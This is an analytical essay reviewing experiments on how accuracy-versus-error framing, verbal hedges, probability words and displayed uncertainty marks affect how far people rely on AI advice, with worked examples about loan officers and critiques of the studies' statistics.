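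Describing an AI system as "90% correct" rather than "10% wrong" is attribute framing, because only the description of its accuracy changes. People usually judge something more favourably when the label is positive. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and others, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when it had a "50% success rate" than when it had a "50% failure rate". If AI advice works the same way, officers will accept more of it when the screen shows how often the system is right rather than how often it is wrong. Whether their decisions improve depends on whether they had been accepting too little advice or too much.

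### A small fall in successes, a doubling of errors

Suppose an update to the bank's system lowers its accuracy from 96% to 92%. Out of 1,000 applications, it used to get 960 right and 40 wrong, and now it gets 920 right and 80 wrong. Someone who reads the accuracy figures sees successes fall by about 4%, while someone who reads the error figures sees errors double.

Both readers have the same information. The update causes 40 extra mistakes per 1,000 applications, so if each mistake costs €5,000, the bank loses another €200,000. An ideal reader would work that out from either figure. A less careful reader may compare each number with the one before it, and so see a fall in accuracy from 96% to 92% as minor but a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% as a failure.

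The gap between the two impressions depends on the system's initial accuracy. If accuracy falls from *a* by an amount *d*, the success rate shrinks by a proportion of *d* ÷ *a*, and the error rate grows by a proportion of *d* ÷ (1 − *a*). The second proportion is *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times as large as the first, which is 24 times at an accuracy of 96% and 4 times at 80%. The two are equal at 50%. So if people react to proportions, framing should matter most for very accurate systems.

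Either comparison can be useful. The employee who handles complaints from wrongly refused applicants will have about twice as much work after the update, so the error figure is more useful to her. An officer deciding whether to follow the system needs to compare its accuracy with her own. If she is right on 88% of files and the system is right on 92%, it has about 5% more successes or a third fewer errors. Either way, she should follow the system when they disagree, unless she knows something about the particular file.

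### Tests with automated advice

Most tests have used an aid that is right 80% of the time, and their results conflict. Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) had people look for a signal letter among other letters with help from an automated aid. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that describing the aid as 80% correct or 20% incorrect affected how people used it. Septiari and Goedono (2019) found that people were more likely to accept recommendations from a decision aid described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one described as "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

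Kim and Song (2020) had people solve a problem with an AI described as having "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate", or with no figure given. Later papers disagree about the result. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, write that people moved further towards the AI's suggestion when they read the accuracy than when they read the error rate. Vicente and Matute write that Kim and Song found no difference between the two, either in that paper or in another from 2023. Both accounts say that people accepted the most advice when they saw no figure. Perhaps they assumed the AI was more than 80% accurate. That would be an effect of content, since either figure would have corrected the assumption.

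Hunsicker and colleagues tested framing on people choosing an AI system rather than following one's advice. They asked 468 people to pick a system for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85%, and an opaque one with 95%. Half the participants saw these figures as error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. All participants also saw each rate as a count out of 100 cases.

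The researchers expected that showing error rates would make people more likely to choose the most accurate system. This was plausible because moving from 85% to 95% accuracy adds only 12% to the successes but removes two-thirds of the errors. Yet framing had no significant effect on people's choices. The odds of preferring more accuracy were 0.81 times as high when people saw accuracy rates as when they saw error rates (95% confidence interval: 0.58 to 1.14), so a moderate effect in the predicted direction remains possible.

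Framing did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. On five-point scales, they rated its competence 0.17 points higher and their trust in it 0.18 points higher when they had read accuracy rates rather than error rates. The differences were small, and framing explained only about 1% of the variation in trust.

### Students looking for a disease

Vicente and Matute tested whether framing protects people from bad advice. In their first experiment, 175 university students played doctors looking for an invented disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples, getting 50 right and mislabelling the 10 with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had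 adopted its systematic mistake.

Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded for simplicity. Two further experiments replaced the figures with a general warning. The table shows how often people made mistakes on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

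| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with the AI off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

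The first experiment's results fall in the order the researchers predicted, and they conclude that stressing the AI's errors helped more than stressing its accuracy. But their statistics don't establish this. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted samples (p = 0.022). That comparison mixes content with framing, because only one group saw a number. The comparison between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", which isolates framing, was not significant (p = 0.997 after correction for multiple tests). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 7-point gap between these two groups in the assisted phase has a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 19 points, so the experiment is compatible with a useful framing effect and with none.

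Vicente and Matute emphasize that "20% wrong" differed significantly from giving no figure while "80% correct" did not, but testing whether the two framings differ from each other requires comparing them directly.

The "80% correct" group gave the highest estimates of the AI's error rate, although it should have given the lowest if mentioning success makes an AI look better. Its estimates averaged 35%, compared with 27% for the "20% wrong" group and 22% for the group given no figure. They also varied much more. Some people in the "80% correct" group may have answered 80 because they remembered that number, although the question asked about errors. If about one in six did, that alone would explain both the high average and the wide spread.

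None of the messages made people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right. But participants could see the right answer for themselves and hardly needed the AI, and a task that people can do almost perfectly alone is unlikely to reveal under-reliance, though it can reveal over-reliance. By contrast, a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay, so a message that makes her doubt the system may lead her to reject good advice along with the bad.

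### Does a warning reframe or add?

In the second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that these systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. When the AI was on, the warned half made fewer mistakes on the samples the AI got wrong, and more of them said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice (93% versus 82%).

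By the equivalence test, this warning adds content, because nobody could work out from "can help to reduce human error" that the AI might be biased. A reader who already knows that every AI system makes mistakes learns little about AI in general, though she may infer that this one needs watching. For her, the warning is mostly a reminder, and its timing and prominence may matter more than its content. It also gives no error rate, so she can't use it to judge how often to overrule the system.

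The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI throughout. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants got 32% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 4% for the group without the AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was turned off. At that stage, people who had never had the AI's help made significantly fewer mistakes than the unwarned group, but not significantly fewer than the warned group. This argument again leaves out the direct comparison between the warned and unwarned groups, who made mistakes on 15% and 24% of samples. That difference was not statistically significant, and the published figures give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18 points. Together with the second experiment, this result makes a benefit fairly likely,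 but the warning was clearly too weak to rely on as the main protection against a biased system.

### Advice about what to choose and what to avoid

A designer can also frame the recommendation itself. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) reports two experiments, with 38 and 74 people, on a card game. In each round of the first experiment, players chose a green or a blue card and won money if they were right or lost money if they were wrong. An adviser recommended green either positively ("Choose the green card; you will receive a reward") or negatively ("Choose the blue card; you will incur a loss"). The adviser was part of the computer program and was right 60% of the time. The instructions presented it as an adviser with more information than the player, so the experiment is evidence about advice in general, not advice that people believe comes from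 an AI.

The researchers fitted a model in which a player learns from each round how good the adviser is and which card has been winning. The player's final choice mixes the two:

chance of choosing a card = *ω* × (chance based on the advice) + (1 − *ω*) × (chance based on experience)

The weight *ω* ranges from 0 (the player ignores the adviser) to 1 (the player ignores experience). *ω* was higher for positive advice, and players' choices also agreed with positive advice more often.

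The second experiment changed the payoffs. Under the "gain frame", a right choice won money and a wrong one cost nothing. Under the "loss frame", a wrong choice lost money and a right one won nothing. Positive advice had more influence in the gain frame, and negative advice had more influence in the loss frame. This pattern was clear in the model's fitted weights but not consistent in the choices themselves, so it depends on how well the model describes the way people play. The two frames also differed in the payoffs themselves, not just in how they were described.

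The two kinds of advice in the first experiment carried the same information, because one card was right and the other wrong in every round. But negative advice was harder to use. Positive advice named the card to pick, while negative advice named the other card in a sentence that began like an instruction to choose it, and the player had to reverse it within six seconds. Some of the preference for positive advice could come from this extra step rather than from tone. "Refuse this loan" and "lending here would lose money" may also differ in how easy they are to use.

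Following the adviser more often did not necessarily help, either. At any given time, one card won about 70% of rounds, and that card changed without warning. A player who knew the current favourite should have backed it even against the advice. If the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to which card won, the favourite would still have won about 61% of the rounds in which the adviser recommended against it.

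### What the choice of words gives away

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) dispute the assumption behind all of this, that a framing effect is a mistake because the same facts should lead to the same decision. They argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener can reasonably guess the glass's past from the phrase. Speakers tend to mention whichever quantity is larger than they expected, so a listener can also infer something about what they expected.

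An AI supplier's choice to state accuracy or error could be evidence of how good its system is. Suppose that half of all suppliers sell a system that beats its rivals and half sell one that doesn't. Of the better ones, 80% advertise an accuracy rate and 20% state an error rate. Of the worse ones, 30% advertise accuracy and 70% state errors, perhaps because their customers have complained. A bank that reads "10% wrong" should then raise its estimate of the chance that the system is one of the worse ones from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. The wording is informative even though the accuracy is 90% either way, because 90% may be a poor result for an easy kind of loan and an excellent one for a hard kind.

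This is a strong objection to calling every framing effect irrational, and it applies well to ratings. Participants rating a system's competence need something to compare it with, and the wording gives them a hint. The results of Hunsicker and colleagues fit this account. Each participant saw all three systems described in the same way, so the wording couldn't favour one over another, and framing changed their ratings without detectably changing their choices. The results also fit the simpler explanation that positive words make people feel a little better about a system, but not enough to change a decision.

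The objection is weaker when the question is whether to follow a particular recommendation. If the loan officer is sure that the system is right on 90% of files like this one and that she is right on 88%, it doesn't matter whether a rival product reaches 97%. The wording should affect her only if it changes her estimate for the files in front of her. That could happen if she suspects that the 90% comes from unusually easy test cases and takes "10% wrong" as a sign that someone at the bank is worried.

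Most screens also use fixed wording. If the bank's template always prints the chance of error, the officer sees the same phrase beside good and bad recommendations and can't use it to tell them apart. At most, she can learn something from it about the bank's attitude to the system, and only once. If she knows that the bank uses error rates for all its software, she doesn't learn even that. An officer who still rejected more advice because of the word "wrong" would then be responding to presentation alone.

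Wording that varies from case to case can add information. Suppose the screen prints "90% likely to be correct" when an application has passed a second check and "10% likely to be wrong" when it has failed. Both sentences state the same probability, but the wording reveals the result of the check, and an officer who noticed the pattern would be right to use it. By the equivalence test, the two sentences would differ in content for anyone who knew the rule. If the wording depended only on the score, say with "correct" above 80% and "wrong" below it, an officer who could already see the score would learn nothing more from the wording.

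Experimenters assign the wording at random, so it carries no information about the system, but participants don't usually know this. Vicente and Matute's students read about the AI's 20% error rate in a sentence that called it important, so they could reasonably have assumed that someone had a reason to stress the errors. Any extra caution might therefore have been sensible. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a coin toss had picked the wording. If the framing effect disappeared in that group, it would have come from the assumption, but if it remained, it would be harder to defend as rational.

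## Uncertainty in words: hedges and first-person statements by chatbots

A chatbot often gives no number for its confidence. It may instead say that a loan applicant is "likely" to repay, or begin its answer with "I'm not sure, but". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, calls words such as "certain", "might" and "maybe" epistemic markers. A hedge is an epistemic marker that signals uncertainty.

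Words such as "likely", like the label "high confidence", carry less information than a number. The bank could tell its officers what "high" means, but chatbot readers are given no definition of "likely" and have to decide for themselves what it means.

### How likely is "likely"?

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in Britain to translate five phrases from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports into percentages. The IPCC defines a range for each phrase.

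| Phrase | IPCC's range | Average translation | Lowest and highest translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 10% | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 27% | 0% and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 47% | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 69% | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 92% | 20% and 100% |

Some of the extreme answers are probably mistakes. For example, someone who translated "exceptionally unlikely" as 95% may have read the scale backwards. But the standard deviations were 11 to 17 points, so ordinary readers also disagreed a good deal.

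This is enough to change decisions. Suppose the bank's system is right on 75% of the files it marks "likely to be correct", and an officer is right on 72% of them, so she should follow the system when they disagree. But the median translation of "likely" was 70%, so at least half of these readers, in her position, would have concluded that they should trust themselves.

"Possible" is even harder to interpret. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of probability words and found that people's translations of "possible" fell into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the human averages from those studies with the answers of 19 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model gave a number from 0 to 100 for 11 words, ten times per word. On average, the models ranked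 the words in the same order as people and closely matched their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for "likely" and "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues also added up the percentages that models and people gave for opposite words. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their percentages would sum to 100. The models' averages summed to about 96, but people's summed to only 85. A writer can therefore reframe "90% correct" as "10% wrong" without changing the content, but can't assume the same when replacing "likely to be correct" with "unlikely to be wrong". If "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85, "unlikely to be wrong" implies a chance of being correct 15 points higher than "likely to be correct" does, although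 people may read the words differently in a full sentence.

A model that gives "likely" about the same probability as people do could still attach the word to answers that are right 40% of the time. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, raise serious concerns about whether models' epistemic markers reflect their actual uncertainty. A model may also misjudge other people's hedges. According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and others found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they rate the statement it describes as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A chatbot that summarises a doctor's letter could therefore misstate how certain the doctor was.

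### A word and a number for the same lottery ticket

People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. Speakers may prefer words partly because vague ones help forecasters keep their credibility after a wrong forecast, an effect for which Bodenberger and Thommes cite evidence. They ran an experiment with 200 people, including the 149 who translated the phrases, to test whether the choice between words and numbers affects decisions. The experiment was about lottery tickets, not AI advice.

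Participants drew a ticket that would pay 200 pence if it won. They saw the chance of winning either as one of the IPCC phrases or as a percentage (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%), and named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher. Under these rules, people do best by naming what the ticket is worth to them.

At 75%, a ticket is worth 150 pence on average. People who saw the number asked for 154 pence, and people who saw "likely" asked for 140. At 50%, a ticket is worth 100 pence on average. The number group asked for 120 pence and the group shown words asked for 109, so here the words brought people closer to the average value. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level. But when Bodenberger and Thommes kept only people who had translated the phrase roughly as intended, and matched them with the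 number group by age and sex, the gaps were 23 pence at 75% and 14 pence at 50%, both significant. They found no significant gap at the other three levels.

They attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's original demonstration, people preferred betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture. The word "likely" leaves the odds partly unknown, even to a reader who guesses them correctly.

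Another possible explanation is that someone who translates "likely" as 75% may also think there is a one-in-three chance that the writer meant 60%. Her average would then be 70%, making the ticket worth 140 pence to her. She would be responding sensibly to the missing information, even if she had no dislike of ambiguity. Under either explanation, an officer who sees "likely to be correct" may give the advice less weight than one who sees "75%", even if both would write down the same number when asked.

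### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

A hedge at the start of an answer is vaguer still, because it doesn't name a rough probability. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such hedges on 404 American crowd workers. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced these answers, with links to sources, in July 2023, and the researchers edited them lightly. Four were right and four were wrong.

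One group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half the answers began instead with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group worked without the AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

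| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly changed all four measures compared with plain answers, but impersonal hedges changed none of them significantly. People without the AI never saw its answers, and their own matched them least often. They were also the most accurate, and they spent 1.6 minutes on each question, against 2.1 for people who saw plain answers. First-person hedges therefore mainly reduced harm that the AI had caused. When an AI is right only half the time, almost anything that sends people to another source will help.

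Later papers summarise this experiment in contradictory ways. Poelitz and colleagues write that the hedges did not improve accuracy, although the first-person group gained nine points. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But the hedges in the experiment were random, and the first-person ones made people less willing to use the system.

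In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. People who saw plain answers were correct 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. People without the AI were correct 77.9% and 64.7% of the time on the same two sets of questions. The researchers could also compare hedged answers with unhedged ones within the two hedged groups.

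| Group | AI's answer | Correct final answers, no hedge | Correct final answers, hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Even with a hedge in front of them, people went along with about half of the wrong answers.

### Doubt about the speaker and doubt about the evidence

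Kim and colleagues describe the three versions of each answer as identical in information apart from the hedge and its perspective. But the two hedges don't have quite the same content. "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, who may not know something that others do, while "It's not clear" describes the evidence, and neither implies the other. If the speaker is badly informed, looking elsewhere should settle the matter, but if the evidence conflicts, another source may be just as unsure.

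When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of participants in the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). A few participants gave more cynical explanations, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

The distinction might also explain an odd pattern. People in the first-person group rejected unhedged wrong answers more often than the plain-answer group did (43.6% against 33.0%), but people in the impersonal group did not (32.8%). If a search engine's answers keep beginning with "I'm not sure", a user may start to doubt its other answers too, whereas "it's not clear" casts doubt only on the question being asked. This is a guess, because the percentages come from separate statistical models and nobody planned the comparison.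 The first-person hedges may also have sounded less certain, since some of them used "I would guess" where the impersonal ones used "it seems like".

The first-person hedge may not work better than the impersonal one. The two hedged groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system. Within each group, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by 14 points, compared with 6 points for a first-person hedge.

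Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested the source of uncertainty more directly in two experiments. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from facts missing from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For a model that predicts house prices, uncertainty is aleatoric when prices vary for reasons nobody recorded and epistemic when the model was trained on too few houses of a certain kind.

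In the first experiment, 80 Americans each estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could revise their estimate. Half had learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty". All of them had passed a test on what their term meant. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the distance that people moved towards the AI:

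reliance = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (middle of the AI's range − first estimate)

People relied less on the AI's advice when the range was wider. The stated source of the uncertainty made no significant difference (p = 0.95). Reliance fell somewhat faster as the range widened when the stated source was the AI's lack of knowledge, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

The second experiment, with another 80 people, gave everyone a range. Half of them also saw how much uncertainty came from each source, on a four-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On average, this breakdown didn't significantly change how far people moved toward the advice (45% of the way with it, 48% without). Among those who saw it, reliance fell from 88% when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 18% when both were very high. The two kinds reduced reliance by similar amounts. In an exploratory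 comparison, people with the breakdown rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often than people who saw only the range.

With about 40 people in each group, Holstein and colleagues could have missed a modest difference. But ignoring the source was also sensible in this task. If a range accurately describes how far off the AI might be, a reader with nothing to add should react to its width and disregard the reason for that width.

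The source of a model's uncertainty matters to someone who has the knowledge the model lacks. Elena, the loan officer who knows small family businesses, should use her own judgement when she reads "the model has seen few businesses like this". Her knowledge helps less when the message is "businesses like this often fail for unpredictable reasons", because the same bad luck would upset her own forecast. Kim and colleagues' participants could look for answers on the web, which may be why the source of the uncertainty mattered more to them than to people guessing house prices. A better test would give the same two messages to estate agents who know the area and to people who don't.

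### Rejecting wrong answers or accepting less of everything

A hedge is useful if it lowers people's agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. In the medical experiment, both hedges lowered agreement with right and wrong answers, and with wrong answers somewhat more. The impersonal hedge cut agreement by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones, while the first-person hedge cut it by 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones.

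Since the hedges were random, they can't have shown people which answers were wrong. People must have found that out by checking elsewhere, which the hedges prompted them to do. When an answer had a first-person hedge, the share who said they had used their own web search rose from 23% to 34%, and the share who said they had relied on the AI's answer fell from 73% to 57%.

Whether random hedges help overall depends on how often the AI is right. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right, so it helps overall only if the AI is right less than 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0), or 74%, of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is 57%. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, a random impersonal hedge would lower their accuracy by about 9 points. These limits are rough because they rest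 on four exploratory estimates and people would probably treat a better AI differently. Still, they suggest that a disclaimer on every answer would make a good chatbot less useful.

Hedges can work better if they appear in the right places. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people in Britain, who read recorded conversations in which a person described puzzle pieces to an AI, which then chose and placed them. Participants couldn't see the board, so they had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

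| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The description added content that let people compare the chosen piece with the one requested. Adding hedges only to wrong moves helped further, and people then judged moves about as well as a group who could see the board. The researchers could limit the hedges to wrong moves only because they knew the right answers.

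The last row uses a signal that a real system could have, based on how widely the model's probability was spread over the available pieces. On these moves, the signal separated right from wrong no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the right moves that it flagged dropped from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their data don't establish harm, because the differences between the last row and the description alone were not statistically significant, but these hedges clearly worked less well than the ones on wrong moves.

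Models sometimes have a better signal than this. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, much of the useful information in the models' internal confidence never reached readers. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match that confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. This tested how people judged the answers, not what they did with them. It does show that words can carry part of a model's confidence to a reader, provided that the confidence is informative and the wording follows it. (A hedge could also mark just the doubtful part of an answer, which the next section takes up.)

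### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI said its models should hedge when a question goes beyond their knowledge. It ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggested phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" for a best guess with a decent chance of being wrong. In 2025, it added a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence the user's behaviour. It also said models should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

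In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution's rule against deception covers misleading people through technically true statements, framing or selective emphasis, as well as through plain falsehoods.

OpenAI's ranking is consistent with the medical experiment, in which people rejected more wrong answers when those answers were hedged. But a ranking doesn't determine how readily a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one ranked above it and on how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The 2025 rule of thumb is also incomplete. Even random hedges influence behaviour, so a change in what users do doesn't show that a hedge has informed them.

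Anthropic's standard of matching words to confidence is closer to what the puzzle experiment supports, but a model can't fully meet it with words alone. If a model is 75% confident and says "likely", one reader will take that to mean 60% and another 90%. "Unlikely to be wrong" would make the same answer sound safer than "likely to be correct", though neither phrase is false. A rule against deceptive framing presumably forbids choosing between them for effect, but doesn't identify which is neutral.

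Developers may also have a reason to depart from that standard. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) used the word game Codenames to vary how much uncertainty a language model expressed in plain text. One of the researchers reports on a project page that medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, regardless of how accurate the model was. If that holds more widely, a developer who tuned wording to such results would give excellent and poor answers the same moderate hedge. Users could then no longer tell the answers apart by their wording, and the best answers would convey less confidence than the model had.

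Putting a number beside the word would remove much of the guesswork. Bodenberger and Thommes cite experiments by Budescu and others in which adding numerical ranges to the IPCC's phrases brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. A chatbot could do the same by writing "likely (about 75%)", as long as its developer had checked that about three in four answers with that label are right.

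## Uncertainty marked on a word, a claim or a whole answer

A label such as "Likely (about 75%)" gives one figure for a whole answer. But a chatbot's answer to a medical question may run to several paragraphs, with some claims much less certain than others. A designer can instead mark uncertainty on single words, or on separate claims and the links between them.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in long answers. The participants marked words, sentences and whole passages, and sometimes doubted whether two statements fitted together. One reader noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968. Marking only one of the dates would not have shown that they conflicted.

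### How to compute a figure for each level

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three displays of a language model's uncertainty and computed the figures differently for each.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. To score a word, the researchers averaged the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and converted the result back:

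uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

Suppose the model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The formula gives the word an uncertainty of 29%. Without averaging, the uncertainty would be 64%, because the chance of getting all three fragments is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more fragments. The screen shaded doubtful words red, and readers could set the threshold for shading.

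At the level of claims, which the paper calls the relation level, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave an uncertainty for each. After a further adjustment, these figures appeared in a diagram of linked boxes. For the whole answer, the model gave a single percentage, which readers saw as a bar with a number.

One question in the study was whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, a fungal infection of the groin. A shortened answer might read: "Fever is not a common symptom. The fungus stays in the skin, although a second, bacterial infection can cause fever." The whole-answer uncertainty for this question was 21%. The other figures below are invented.

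| Display | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| Words | "stays" 60%, every other word below 10% |
| Claims | "Fever is not a common symptom" 21%; for: "The fungus stays in the skin" 5%; against: "A second infection can cause fever" 40% |
| Whole answer | 21% |

The 60% on "stays" may only mean that the model could just as well have written "remains". A word can also have a high probability in a false sentence, because its probability depends on the words before it. After "Fever is not a common", the word "symptom" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the sentence is true.

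The diagram's top box shows the single score, but readers can't reconstruct the diagram from "21%", and they can't work out either one from the shaded words. By the equivalence test, a designer who replaces the bar with shading changes the content as well as the layout.

### What the marks did to people's decisions

Villavicencio and colleagues gave eight yes-or-no medical questions to 192 American crowd workers, none of whom worked in medicine. The questions were adapted in the same way as those in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges. GPT-4o mini, long since surpassed by newer models, wrote the answers, four of them right and four wrong. The participants were in four groups of 48. One group saw the answers without marks, and the other three each saw one of the displays. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

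| | No marks | Words | Claims | Whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Marking uncertainty on words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI (odds ratio 1.62), but about equally for right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell the two apart. The result is a little fragile because the study compared three displays with the unmarked answers on ten outcomes measured question by question, and chance alone would be expected to make one or two of these thirty comparisons significant at the 5% level.

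Marking uncertainty on claims or on the whole answer left agreement about the same but significantly lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, by 0.40 and 0.23 standard deviations respectively. This may have been an improvement, since people who saw no marks rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty figures were too low and the questions too hard. But the whole-answer scores were quite informative on these questions, and participants mostly failed to use them. The AI's four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of its four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. In 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher figure. A participant who reversed the AI's answer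 whenever its uncertainty was above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, compared with three for someone who always copied it. Seven questions are too few to judge the model by.

### Fewer searches, same agreement

People who saw the diagram of claims checked less than people who saw no marks. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (odds ratio 0.81). They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI's (74%, compared with 68%). The paper gives lower click rates for the same group in another analysis, so the size of the drop in clicks is uncertain.

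Less checking can do harm even if agreement stays the same, because the marks come from the same model as the answer. If the model is confidently wrong, its marks will be reassuring too, and only an outside source can reveal the mistake. If two people accept an answer, one after reading the drug's official label and the other after looking at the diagram, they count equally towards the agreement rate, but only the first would have found out if the answer had been wrong. Checking also teaches people how reliable the AI is. Some participants found that the AI's links were dead and realised that it made things up.

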